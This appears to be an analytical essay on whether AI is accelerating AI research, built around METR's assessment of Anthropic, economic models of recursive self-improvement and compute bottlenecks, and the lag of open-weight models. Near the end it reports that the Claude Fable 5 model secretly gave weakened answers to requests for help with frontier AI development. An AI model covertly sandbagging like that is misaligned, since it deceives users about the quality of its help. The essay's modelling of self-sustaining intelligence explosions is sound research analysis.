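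METR had already criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February. In May, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its case, and noted that the report relied heavily on evidence the public couldn't see. METR objected to a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up a lot before AI could do all of it. Six months later, METR reported roughly this situation.

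The November assessment is more credible because METR had shown that it was willing to contradict Anthropic and because, according to Zvi, its team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration. The benchmark trend is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's models are improving faster. The 80% figure is much weaker evidence because outsiders can't check it.

### How a twelvefold gain fits a doubled pace

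Uplift is how many times more a person or team gets done with AI than without it. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated their uplift from its best internal model at around 12, about double what they had reported a few months earlier with a model called Mythos 5. METR considers the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers. Even if the staff were right, Anthropic's models wouldn't improve 12 times as fast.

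Amdahl's law gives one reason. Suppose that AI makes 80% of a researcher's work go ten times faster and doesn't help with the other 20%. The whole job then goes

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10) = 1 / 0.28 ≈ 3.6

times faster. The unaided work, once a fifth of the researcher's time, now takes up about 70% of it. If AI did its part instantly, the total gain would still be only fivefold.

Researchers also have to wait for experiments, and AI labour doesn't supply the chips to run them. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates the uplift needed to produce the doubled pace. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence. She reasons that models improve through both more training compute and better algorithms, so if compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to supply all of the extra progress. They would have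 to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, if they supplied between half and two-thirds of earlier progress. To allow for doubt about AI's share of the acceleration, she uses 2 to 3.

Progress in algorithms depends in turn on both research labour and compute for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, so that progress is proportional to

√(labour × experiment compute).

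With the same compute, developers need 4 to 9 times the labour to make algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast. This rises to about 10 times in one estimate, which accounts for faster research also using up the easy discoveries sooner. Here, a tenfold uplift means that each researcher does ten days' work in a day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would have to coordinate.

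Cotra points out that her figure of 10 is close to the 12 in the polls, but whether the two are comparable depends on what the staff were rating. If they rated their whole job, an uplift of 12 is about what a doubled pace requires. If they rated only the tasks they give to Claude, the gain across their whole job is smaller, by Amdahl's law. The 3.6-fold gain in the example would make algorithms improve only about 1.9 times as fast, and the models themselves 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast.

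The wording of the survey question therefore matters a great deal. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, raised this issue in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, about an earlier survey in which staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. The group wanted Anthropic to publish the question and say how long people had spent answering it, and suggested that Anthropic leave such surveys out of its technical reports if it doesn't think they mean much.

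### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR's 80% is AI's share of the increase in pace. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of that increase, and the pace without AI would have been about 1.2.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd doubted that AI had made Anthropic's researchers productive enough to explain why Mythos Preview did unusually well in the spring of 2026. He thought it more likely that Anthropic had trained a much larger model, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use. A jump in size brings later progress forward but can't sustain the same rate of improvement. Todd's doubts were reasonable at the time, but they now look weaker because the internal models that followed also improved quickly and METR found that training compute wasn't growing faster than before.

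Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress across the industry since 2023 on three of the four measures it examined. This is apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer and which improved two to three times as fast as other models. Reasoning models probably explain the industry's speed-up before October 2025 better than they explain Anthropic's since then. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, so METR's earlier period already includes part of their effect.

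The most serious objection concerns compute for research. METR excluded faster growth in *training* compute, but researchers also use compute to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips to match. He uses a model in which progress in software is proportional to

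labour⁰·⁵⁵ × R&D compute⁰·⁴⁵.

If labour and compute grow by the same factor, labour contributes 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale and compute contributes 45%. Multiplying METR's 80% by labour's 55% would put AI's share at 44%, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that it is below half.

The fivefold rise in Anthropic's spending on compute that doesn't serve customers is consistent with this, but the company's accounts don't separate training, research and internal use, or show whether research compute grew faster than in earlier years. It's also debatable how to count chips that Anthropic bought because AI had made its researchers more productive, since Anthropic also needed the money to buy them. If the lower figure is right, the research cycle depends more on the revenue cycle than METR's 80% suggests.

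### Evidence that AI helps less

METR's best-known experiment found that AI slowed people down. In a trial published in July 2025, METR asked 16 experienced open-source programmers to complete 246 tasks on software they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The programmers expected AI to save them 24% of their time. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards the programmers still believed it had saved them 20%.

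The slowdown result is out of date, since the programmers used tools from early 2025. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) covers newer data on software developers, in which programmers from the first trial appeared to finish tasks in about 18% less time with AI, though the margin of error included no saving. Many programmers had also become unwilling to work without AI, which probably hid some of the benefit. The first trial still shows how badly people can misjudge their own speed, which is a good reason to discount the Slack polls.

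Tests of whether AI can do research alone have also had disappointing results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar result. The study covers only two papers, and its models are older than the ones METR assessed. Its findings are consistent with METR's, because an agent that does all the engineering can save a researcher weeks even if its conclusions are poor. They suggest that choosing and judging were still the weak steps in mid-2026.

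The writer Ramez Naam raised a different doubt in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026). He looked at how OpenAI's models had done on tasks from the company's real research and saw that their performance had stayed flat, when an accelerating loop should have improved it. Naam was writing before METR's assessment and about another company, so both could be right. But his reading is a reason not to assume that METR's findings at Anthropic apply to every frontier developer.

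Forecasters have also underestimated the speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Zvi. On all this evidence, AI very probably speeds up Anthropic's research by more than that, but it is still unclear whether it adds a third to the pace or nearly doubles it. The size of the speed-up affects whether it compounds.

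### Improving people and models together

For now, most of the gain seems to come from people working with models. Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster, two AI researchers at Meta, propose in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) that developers make this collaboration the goal and train models specifically to do research with people, from choosing problems to running experiments and analysing errors. The people should also get better at research, much as Licklider and Engelbart had hoped.

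Weston and Foerster argue that having people and models do AI research together would be faster and safer than trying to build an AI that improves itself. It would be faster because people and models are good at different things, and fully autonomous research may take a long time to achieve. It would be safer because people who take part in each step can notice when the work is going wrong and change direction. They could also work with the models to study how to make AI safe.

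The claim about speed fits the evidence from 2026 quite well. METR found that most of AI's contribution at Anthropic came from assistance, and the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study failed at the kind of judgement people could have supplied. But the proposal has not been tested by experiment, and nobody has compared a model trained for collaboration with one trained to work alone.

Amdahl's law also gives developers a reason to reduce people's part in research in the long run. Once models do most steps quickly, the steps left to people take up most of the time, and a developer in a race can save the most time by removing them. Weston and Foerster would answer that people's work should get faster too. Models can probably help people read, plan and check results more quickly, but it's hard to see how people could keep up if models went on improving at the current rate. A developer might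 then have to choose between speed and human understanding of the research. Current measures reward speed. Anthropic's index rises when Claude needs less help, and OpenAI's next milestone is a researcher that is itself an AI. Neither company publishes a comparable measure of how much its researchers have learned or how well they understand the work that models do for them.

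## Whether faster research feeds on itself

METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. AI may have sped up research once, in which case the pace will settle at its new level or gradually fall back towards the old one. Or each better model may speed up work on its successor by so much that the pace keeps rising. One measurement of the pace isn't enough to distinguish these possibilities, because either could produce the same doubling.

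*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a reproduction number, a term from epidemiology, to distinguish progress that feeds on itself from progress that is only fast. The number compares the strength of the feedback from better models with the rate at which further progress gets harder. When it is above 1, improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. The number could rise above 1 for a developer before anyone noticed an acceleration. Progress could also be fast with the number below 1, for example because a company had just bought a lot of chips.

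### A model of research that improves itself

Most work on the question starts from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it is

d*A*/d*t* = *θ* × *A*^*φ* × *L*^*λ*.

*A* is software quality, which analysts usually measure by how little compute it takes to reach a given level of capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the compute needed for a model at the level of GPT-2 fell about 700-fold from 2019 to 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. The left side, d*A*/d*t*, is the speed at which *A* rises, *L* is research effort, and *θ* is a constant that sets the units.

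The two exponents matter most. *λ* describes how much progress extra effort brings at a given moment. If *λ* is 1, twice the effort brings twice the progress. If it is below 1, twice the effort brings less than twice the progress, because researchers duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other. *φ* describes how past progress affects later progress. If *φ* is below 1, each doubling of *A* takes more effort than the last, and if it is above 1, progress would accelerate even with a fixed number of human researchers.

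Suppose that *φ* is below 1 and AI causes a one-time tenfold increase in research effort. Progress immediately gets faster by a factor of 10^*λ*. But if effort then grows only as quickly as it did before, the growth rate of *A* gradually returns to its old level, leaving the developer with better software than it would otherwise have had.

The outcome can change if AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on those chips, so *L* rises in proportion to *A*. The speed of progress is then proportional to *A*^(*φ* + *λ*), and the growth rate keeps rising only if *φ* + *λ* is above 1. For *φ* below 1, this is the same as

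*r* = *λ* / (1 − *φ*) > 1.

Here *r* means the returns to research, whereas the earlier example used *r* for the share of each gain. Both have their threshold at 1. Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(1 − *φ* − *λ*) times as long as the one before. The table sets 1 − *φ* at 0.5 and assumes the first doubling takes a year.

| | *λ* = 0.6 | *λ* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| *r* | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Each doubling, compared with the last | about 7% shorter | about 7% longer |
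| Time for ten doublings | 7.5 years | 13.9 years |
| Length of the next doubling | 6 months | 2 years |

Just above the threshold, progress therefore speeds up only gradually. With *r* at 1.2, software has to become about a thousand times better before the doubling time halves. The formula gives an infinite *A* after just under 15 years, but real software would run into limits before that.

### Estimates of *r*

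Davidson and Eth argued in a 2025 report for Forethought, a research group, that fully automated AI research could start an acceleration of this kind. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden then modelled how fast and how far it might go. The four uncertain inputs to their model are the initial speed-up from automation, the distance to the limits of software, the losses from many researchers working in parallel, and *r*.

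In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) tried to estimate *r* from the history of several fields. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* summarises the results. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) added language models to the fields covered.

| Field | Measure of research effort | *r* |
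|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, a chess program | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) |
| Computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical solver | Number of authors | Medians above 1, with wide ranges |
| Language models, whole field | Number of papers | Above 1, including the 90% range |
| Language models, OpenAI | Staff and compute | About 0.96 |
| US economy | Economy-wide research | 0.25 to 0.32 |

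The best data are for chess, where Stockfish's developers estimate how much playing strength each new version gains. Epoch AI converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. The resulting estimate is slightly below 1, but its standard error is large enough that the true value could be above 1. Solvers, computer vision and reinforcement learning each had only one average rate of progress, so each of those estimates is based on a single data point.

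The OpenAI estimate divides the growth of software quality by the growth of research effort. Training efficiency tripled each year, while OpenAI's compute grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold. Ho and Whitfill give compute two-thirds of the weight because they guess that it takes about two-thirds of research spending. In natural logarithms, this is

1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

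Both language-model estimates miss part of the research effort. A count of language papers leaves out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which came from computer vision. OpenAI's figures leave out academic research that the company learned from. Academic staff and compute probably grew more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would raise *r*.

I wouldn't put much weight on whether any single estimate is slightly above or below 1.

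Economists built the Jones model for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, but automated research could multiply research inputs by orders of magnitude within a few years. The model also represents progress as an increase in the number of AI researchers, though a developer may care more about making them smarter. Ho and Whitfill point out that nobody knows whether making researchers twice as smart is worth as much as having twice as many.

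### Chips as a second input

Ho and Whitfill calculate that if compute for experiments accounts for two-thirds of research effort and stays fixed while AI labour grows, the effective *r* falls to a third of its value, which puts all their estimates below 1.

That correction assumes a particular relationship between compute and labour. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a more general one, in which research effort is

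*F* = (*γK*^*ρ* + (1 − *γ*)*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*).

*K* is research compute, *L* is labour (human or AI), *γ* is the weight on compute, and *ρ* describes how easily one can replace the other. Economists usually convert *ρ* into the elasticity of substitution, *σ* = 1/(1 − *ρ*). If *σ* is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, so better thinking can make up for running fewer experiments, perhaps by choosing them more carefully. If *σ* is below 1, they are complements, and adding labour helps little without more compute.

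If compute is fixed and AI can replace human researchers completely, the condition for runaway growth depends on *σ*:

- *σ* above 1: *φ* + *λ* must exceed 1, as in the model without compute.
- *σ* equal to 1: *φ* + (1 − *γ*)*λ* must exceed 1.
- *σ* below 1: *φ* alone must exceed 1.

The accelerating case in the earlier table, with *φ* at 0.5 and *λ* at 0.6, still accelerates if *σ* is above 1. If *σ* equals 1 and compute has two-thirds of the weight, the sum is only 0.7 and growth fades. Whitfill and Wu find the last condition implausible, because people alone would then be enough to cause an explosion.

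If compute and AI labour are complements, compute limits how much extra labour can speed up research, but the limit may be high. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson calculates that with *ρ* at −0.2 (*σ* of about 0.83), unlimited AI labour would speed up software progress about 30-fold. Equal weights on compute and labour give a similar limit, 0.5^(1/−0.2) = 32. Compute would then prevent endless acceleration, but after this one-time speed-up a developer would make about as much progress in a year as it would otherwise make in 30.

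Tasks that only people can do create a similar limit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) shows that if AI can do a share *α* of research tasks, unlimited compute raises research capacity by at most a factor of

1 / (1 − *α*)^(1/(1 − *σ*)),

where *σ* now measures how well one task can replace another. If AI can do 80% of tasks and no task can replace another, the limit is fivefold, as under Amdahl's law. With *σ* at 0.5, it is 25-fold. If AI then learns to do 95% of tasks, the limit rises to 400-fold, so research could speed up again each time AI takes over more of the work.

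### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure *σ* from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. If developers responded by buying much more compute per employee, compute and researchers are probably substitutes.

On this basis, *σ* was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. But frontier models also grew, so testing whether an idea works at the frontier may require a larger experiment than before. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu therefore counted how many near-frontier experiments a developer's compute could run. *σ* was then −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If *σ* were zero, extra labour would achieve nothing without more experiments.

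The data can't show which version is right. They cover only 27 combinations of company and year, and some of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu also had no record of research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. If the true share varied much, both results could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong. The first result is also less stable than the paper suggests. Another way of calculating compute prices reduces it to 0.89, which would make compute and labour complements.

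The disagreement is largely about whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale have also needed the most compute to find and validate. A reply on the forum LessWrong points out that researchers first found the three largest advances Josephson discusses in experiments that needed only about an hour on a single H100 GPU. One of these was the Transformer, the design behind most language models. A small experiment may be enough to discover an idea, but a developer still has to decide which of many promising ideas to trust in an expensive training run.

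Better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so developers may be able to run more experiments on the same chips. If *A* doubles, those chips could run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments of a given difficulty. Growth could then accelerate even if compute and labour were complements. This works only if experiments don't have to grow with frontier models. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, developers use the better software to train a more ambitious model, and an experiment close to that model in size takes as large a share of their chips as before.

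### *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*

Whitfill and Wu later worked with Cunningham and six other economists on a broader analysis that covers revenue and data as well as research. The September 2026 version of the paper describes AI development as a network in which each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticities along each loop to get its strength. In their results, they ask about "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour, and avoid the term "recursive self-improvement".

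The full model has these feedback channels:

- Better algorithms make the next improvement easier or harder to find.
- Better algorithms produce more capable models, which help find better algorithms. This is the core loop.
- More capable models bring in revenue, which pays for training compute and data, which produce more capable models.
- Revenue also pays for experiments and for running AI researchers, which produce better algorithms.

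Progress sustains its own acceleration if the remaining three channels, adjusted for how much harder improvements get, add up to more than 1. The core loop could therefore be too weak alone but strong enough when combined with revenue. It could also weaken if people, chips or data become scarce.

Acceleration could also be real but short-lived, according to the paper. If training consists of two processes and AI can improve only one, progress stalls once that process takes hardly any compute, because the other then uses nearly all of it. Some software also has a limit on how much it can improve. A kernel that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as fast.

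Acceleration could also be narrow. Models might become much better at finding algorithms that score well on benchmarks without becoming much better at most paid work. This would keep the core loop going but do less to raise revenue.

### The rough calculation

Cunningham and colleagues had enough data to try a calculation only for the core loop. They left out the economic channels for simplicity, and because they expect them to be slower. The condition is

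*r* × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to software quality) > 1.

They set *r* at 1 because training efficiency, research staff and experiment compute had all roughly tripled each year. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a model's score rises by about 6.5 points when its training compute grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). They assumed that better software has the same effect as more compute. Each extra point would then have to raise research productivity by 1/6.5, or about 15%.

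For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues used the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff had reported with Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly found any uplift. A fourfold uplift over 16 points works out to about 9% per point, since 4^(1/16) is about 1.09. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also describes people's work, while much of research effort is compute. They conclude that the loops weren't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but seemed to be getting stronger.

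This conclusion depends heavily on the estimate that training efficiency triples each year, which covers only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The paper also cites an estimate of tenfold a year for the whole process. With the same growth in research effort, that would make *r* about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, which the 9% would exceed. An estimate of 2.5-fold a year for frontier pretraining raises the threshold to about 18%. In a note from July, METR (2026) quotes two of the economists, Cunningham and Whitfill, calling the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They also wrote that they couldn't rule out a substantial acceleration.

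The paper also contains evidence on both sides. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests its researchers find them increasingly useful. In an Anthropic test of research decisions, Mythos Preview did better than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025.

A METR experiment shows how quickly AI agents can run out of improvements. It used NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible. The volunteers had already made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR estimated that each further 1% would take about $2,500 of human work. METR gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and up to $10,000 each. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but according to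 Cunningham and colleagues their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that picks the low apples and leaves the rest to people. A better model can reach higher apples, but running the same model for longer soon stops helping.

### Does the later evidence from Anthropic change this?

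In Anthropic's October polls, staff estimated an uplift of about 12, which appears to put the core loop much closer to the threshold. Over 16 index points, the required uplift is roughly *e*^(16/6.5), or about 11.7. But Anthropic's best internal model is presumably more capable than Opus 4.8. If it scored 20 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the required uplift would be about 22.

Averages since early 2025 may also hide what the newest models add. The reported doubling of uplift since Mythos 5 would meet the threshold if the newer model scored less than about 4.5 points (6.5 × ln 2) higher than Mythos 5. If labour accounts for only a third of research effort, the gap would have to be less than 1.5 points. This calculation depends on the polls, which are weak evidence.

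METR's own estimate of a doubled pace is better evidence that the loop has become stronger. It doesn't show that the acceleration sustains itself, because Anthropic was also adding staff and chips. The September conclusion therefore looks less secure, but nobody has shown it is wrong.

The clearest sign of a self-sustaining loop would be research that kept speeding up while the developer's staff and compute stayed the same. No company is likely to hold these constant for long, so outsiders would have to subtract the effect of changes in them. Anthropic's acceleration factor should keep rising with each new model if the loop sustains itself. A one-time push from AI should instead leave the factor near 2 or falling, unless the company's other inputs start growing faster.

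Developers could find out sooner by randomly giving some researchers the newest model and others the previous one, then measuring how much more research the first group completes. They could also vary the compute that teams receive to help measure *σ*. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper option than these experiments, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. They also ask developers to publish how fast their algorithms improve and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI agents.

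### Who gains from a research loop

If compute limits research, the developers with the most chips for experiments gain the most. AI labour would still help every developer, but each would run short of compute for experiments, and those with more chips would run short later. The research cycle would then depend on the revenue cycle, because a developer would need money for compute to turn more productive researchers into faster progress. This would favour Google, which owns its chips, and any developer that can keep paying to rent them.

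Some algorithms may also be useful only to developers with a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. Once *A* is larger than *T*, better algorithms add nothing until the developer gets more compute. A small company could obtain all of a leader's methods and still be unable to benefit from most of them.

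If good ideas can replace experiments, a lead in research matters more. Suppose two developers follow the same path a year apart, and the leader's software is at first twice as good as the follower's. In the earlier case with *r* at 1.2, the leader's software would be about 3.5 times as good by the time it had improved a thousandfold. With *r* at 0.8, it would be only about 1.4 times as good. The follower is a year behind in both cases, but software improves more in a year when progress is accelerating.

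Ho and Whitfill add that developers in such a race might focus on automating research instead of on products, so progress could accelerate before most of the world knew about it. Amodei argued in 2025 that a temporary lead could become a durable advantage because AI systems can help make smarter ones. For that to happen through ideas alone, *r* would have to stay above 1 for long enough, and rivals would have to learn the leader's ideas slowly. If rivals could copy each improvement within weeks, the leader would be weeks ahead instead of a year, and even a strongly accelerating loop would take much longer to turn that into a large lead.

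## Whether the leaders pull away or rivals catch up

The leader's rivals run the same feedback loop, and many rely partly on the leader's own models, which they can rent once they go on sale. The size of a lead therefore depends on how long a developer can keep an improvement to itself and how quickly others can copy it.

### Models that rivals can't use

Delaney and Acharya (2025) report in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that new models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google spend months inside the company before the public can use them. In August 2025, OpenAI had a model that had reached gold-medal level in a leading mathematics competition, but its release was still months away. Some of this time is spent on safety testing. But Delaney and Acharya point out that a developer whose model speeds up research also has a strong reason to keep it from competitors, who could use it to speed up their own.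 Google already had a coding assistant, trained on the company's private data, that only its own engineers could use.

A head start becomes more valuable as models do more of the research. If a new model doubles the pace of research and its developer is the only one using it for six months, the developer makes a year's progress in that time while its rivals make half a year's.

Safety can also be a reason to limit access. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to chosen partners. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company considered models of this class too dangerous for general release because they were much better at finding software vulnerabilities. On 9 June Anthropic released the first Mythos-class model to the public, Claude Fable 5, with new safeguards. OpenAI has likewise limited the full cyber functions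 of GPT-6 Astra to chosen partners. A developer's own staff can keep using a model it restricts, so even a restriction made purely for safety may widen its lead. Withholding a whole model hinders a rival laboratory much more than withholding only the model's cyber functions, since AI research rarely involves breaking into computers.

### Limits on using a model to build a rival

Anthropic went further with Fable 5, the model behind the episode that Konwinski criticised. In a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, which reports on its safety, Anthropic disclosed that Fable would give weakened answers to requests for help with frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Fable openly moved users to a less capable model when it restricted requests about cybersecurity or biology, but it would not tell them when it weakened answers about AI development.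 Anthropic expected the policy to affect about 0.03% of traffic, but that figure is a poor measure of its effect on competitors, because very few of Fable's users build frontier models.

Researchers began to protest within hours. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was letting itself use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, so the frontier would keep advancing and the imbalance of power would grow. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on science and technology, thought the policy gave much more weight to the suspicion that AI companies exaggerate safety concerns to justify monopolistic behaviour. Anthropic had defended the restriction as a way to avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

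Anthropic soon apologised and made the restriction visible. According to a company statement that Willison reproduces, Fable now passes such requests to the older Opus 4.8 and tells the user. Anthropic explained that a robust visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it for weaknesses, while a hidden one can be narrower and catch fewer innocent requests by mistake. A rival laboratory still gets a weaker model for this kind of work, and Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals.

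The developers' contract terms against building competing models have a similar purpose, but a developer can enforce them only if it notices a breach. Brookings reports that Amodei has admitted Anthropic is "not perfectly good" at stopping other companies from using its models internally.

### Why cheaper training doesn't close the gap by itself

The cost of training a model to a given standard falls quickly. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. One might expect this to let small developers catch up, but Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, show why it may not. They define compute efficiency as the performance a developer gets for each dollar of training compute. It rises when chips get cheaper or algorithms improve, with two consequences:

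- **Access effect:** a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it.
- **Performance effect:** a given budget buys more performance, so the developers with the largest budgets reach levels that nobody has reached before.

Suppose that efficiency rises 2.5-fold a year, and that one developer spends $1 billion on each training run and another spends $100 million.

| | Today | In 1 year | In 2.5 years |
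|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of matching today's best model | $1 billion | $400 million | about $100 million |
| Larger developer's budget, in today's terms | $1 billion | $2.5 billion | about $10 billion |
| Smaller developer's budget, in today's terms | $100 million | $250 million | about $1 billion |

After two and a half years, the smaller developer can afford to train a model as good as today's best, but its rival can still spend ten times as much. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise by about 6.5 points for each factor of *e* in training compute, so a tenfold difference in compute keeps the rival about 15 points ahead (6.5 × ln 10), however cheap training becomes.

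Pilz and colleagues assume for simplicity that each developer's spending is constant, that all developers benefit equally from better chips and algorithms, and that nobody can use anyone else's model. The first two assumptions favor followers, because in practice the largest developers have raised their spending faster than others and may keep their best methods secret. The third understates what followers can do, because a small company can rent a leader's model or download an open-weight one.

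The value of a lead also depends on the task. On tasks with a performance ceiling, others catch up. Software could already read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a richer developer has almost nothing left to gain there. Other capabilities appear only above some threshold, and the first developer to cross it may have the market to itself for a while. In algorithmic trading or litigation, even a slight advantage over an opponent can be very valuable. A leader may also keep its customers after its technical advantage has gone, for instance by building its model into software they already use.

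### How far behind open-weight models are

The best-measured followers are the developers of open-weight models, and most of the strongest of these models are now Chinese. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model wasn't significantly better. The average lag was four months, or 8 index points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11). This test is lenient, since an open model counts as having caught up if it wins in at least 5% of resampled versions of the benchmark data. If it must score higher outright, the lag is six months.

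The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu) released in June 2026, with earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on networks, which require planning over many steps, it only matched Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI is less confident in the second comparison because it had fewer simulations than short tasks. In its tests of open models from January to September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

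*How far behind are open models*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, measured the lag between closed and open models on 17 benchmarks. The lag is the time from when a closed model first reaches a given score to when an open model does. It was about twice as long on benchmarks whose questions are private.

| Test | Period or model | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (Epoch AI) | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
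| Epoch Capabilities Index (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 months |
| Simulated network attacks (AISI) | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | just under 7 months |
| Public benchmarks (LessWrong post) | 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Private benchmarks (LessWrong post) | 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | about 7 months |
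| Epoch AI's cyber index (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Open-model developers may do better on public benchmarks because they have trained on the questions, or on very similar ones, in which case private benchmarks are more accurate. The gap between open and closed models could be even larger in real work, since closed developers have more business customers to learn from. But people who run private benchmarks often use outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and these companies sometimes run open models slightly badly, so the private results may understate how good those models are.

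The sources disagree about whether the lag is growing. The LessWrong post finds that it has grown since January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model, while AISI found it shrinking on cyber tasks. But AISI's comparison came too early to show whether open models could match the large jump in cyber skills that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The first evidence on that question came from a joint test by AISI and its US counterpart, reported in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 scored 32% on developing exploits for a web browser's flaws, while the leading US models scored 76% with their safeguards switched off. Kimi K3 did beat GLM-5.2, which scored 24%.

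Epoch AI's October figure of six to seven months comes from different tests than AISI's earlier figure, so it doesn't prove that the cyber gap has widened. On this evidence, open-weight models have stayed roughly three to ten months behind the public frontier for several years, without clearly catching up or falling further behind.

### How followers keep up with less compute

This is closer than their budgets would suggest. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as Zhipu and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI used about 11 times as much compute to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, though its figure for GPT-5 is speculative. By the same conversion as before, that difference is worth about 16 points. Kimi K2.5 came out almost six months after GPT-5, and better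 algorithms might have made up 3 to 7 of those points in that time, but it scored only 2 points lower than GPT-5.

One possible explanation is distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer that is behind sends the stronger model many requests, selects the best answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This saves the developer much of the work of finding out how to get good answers.

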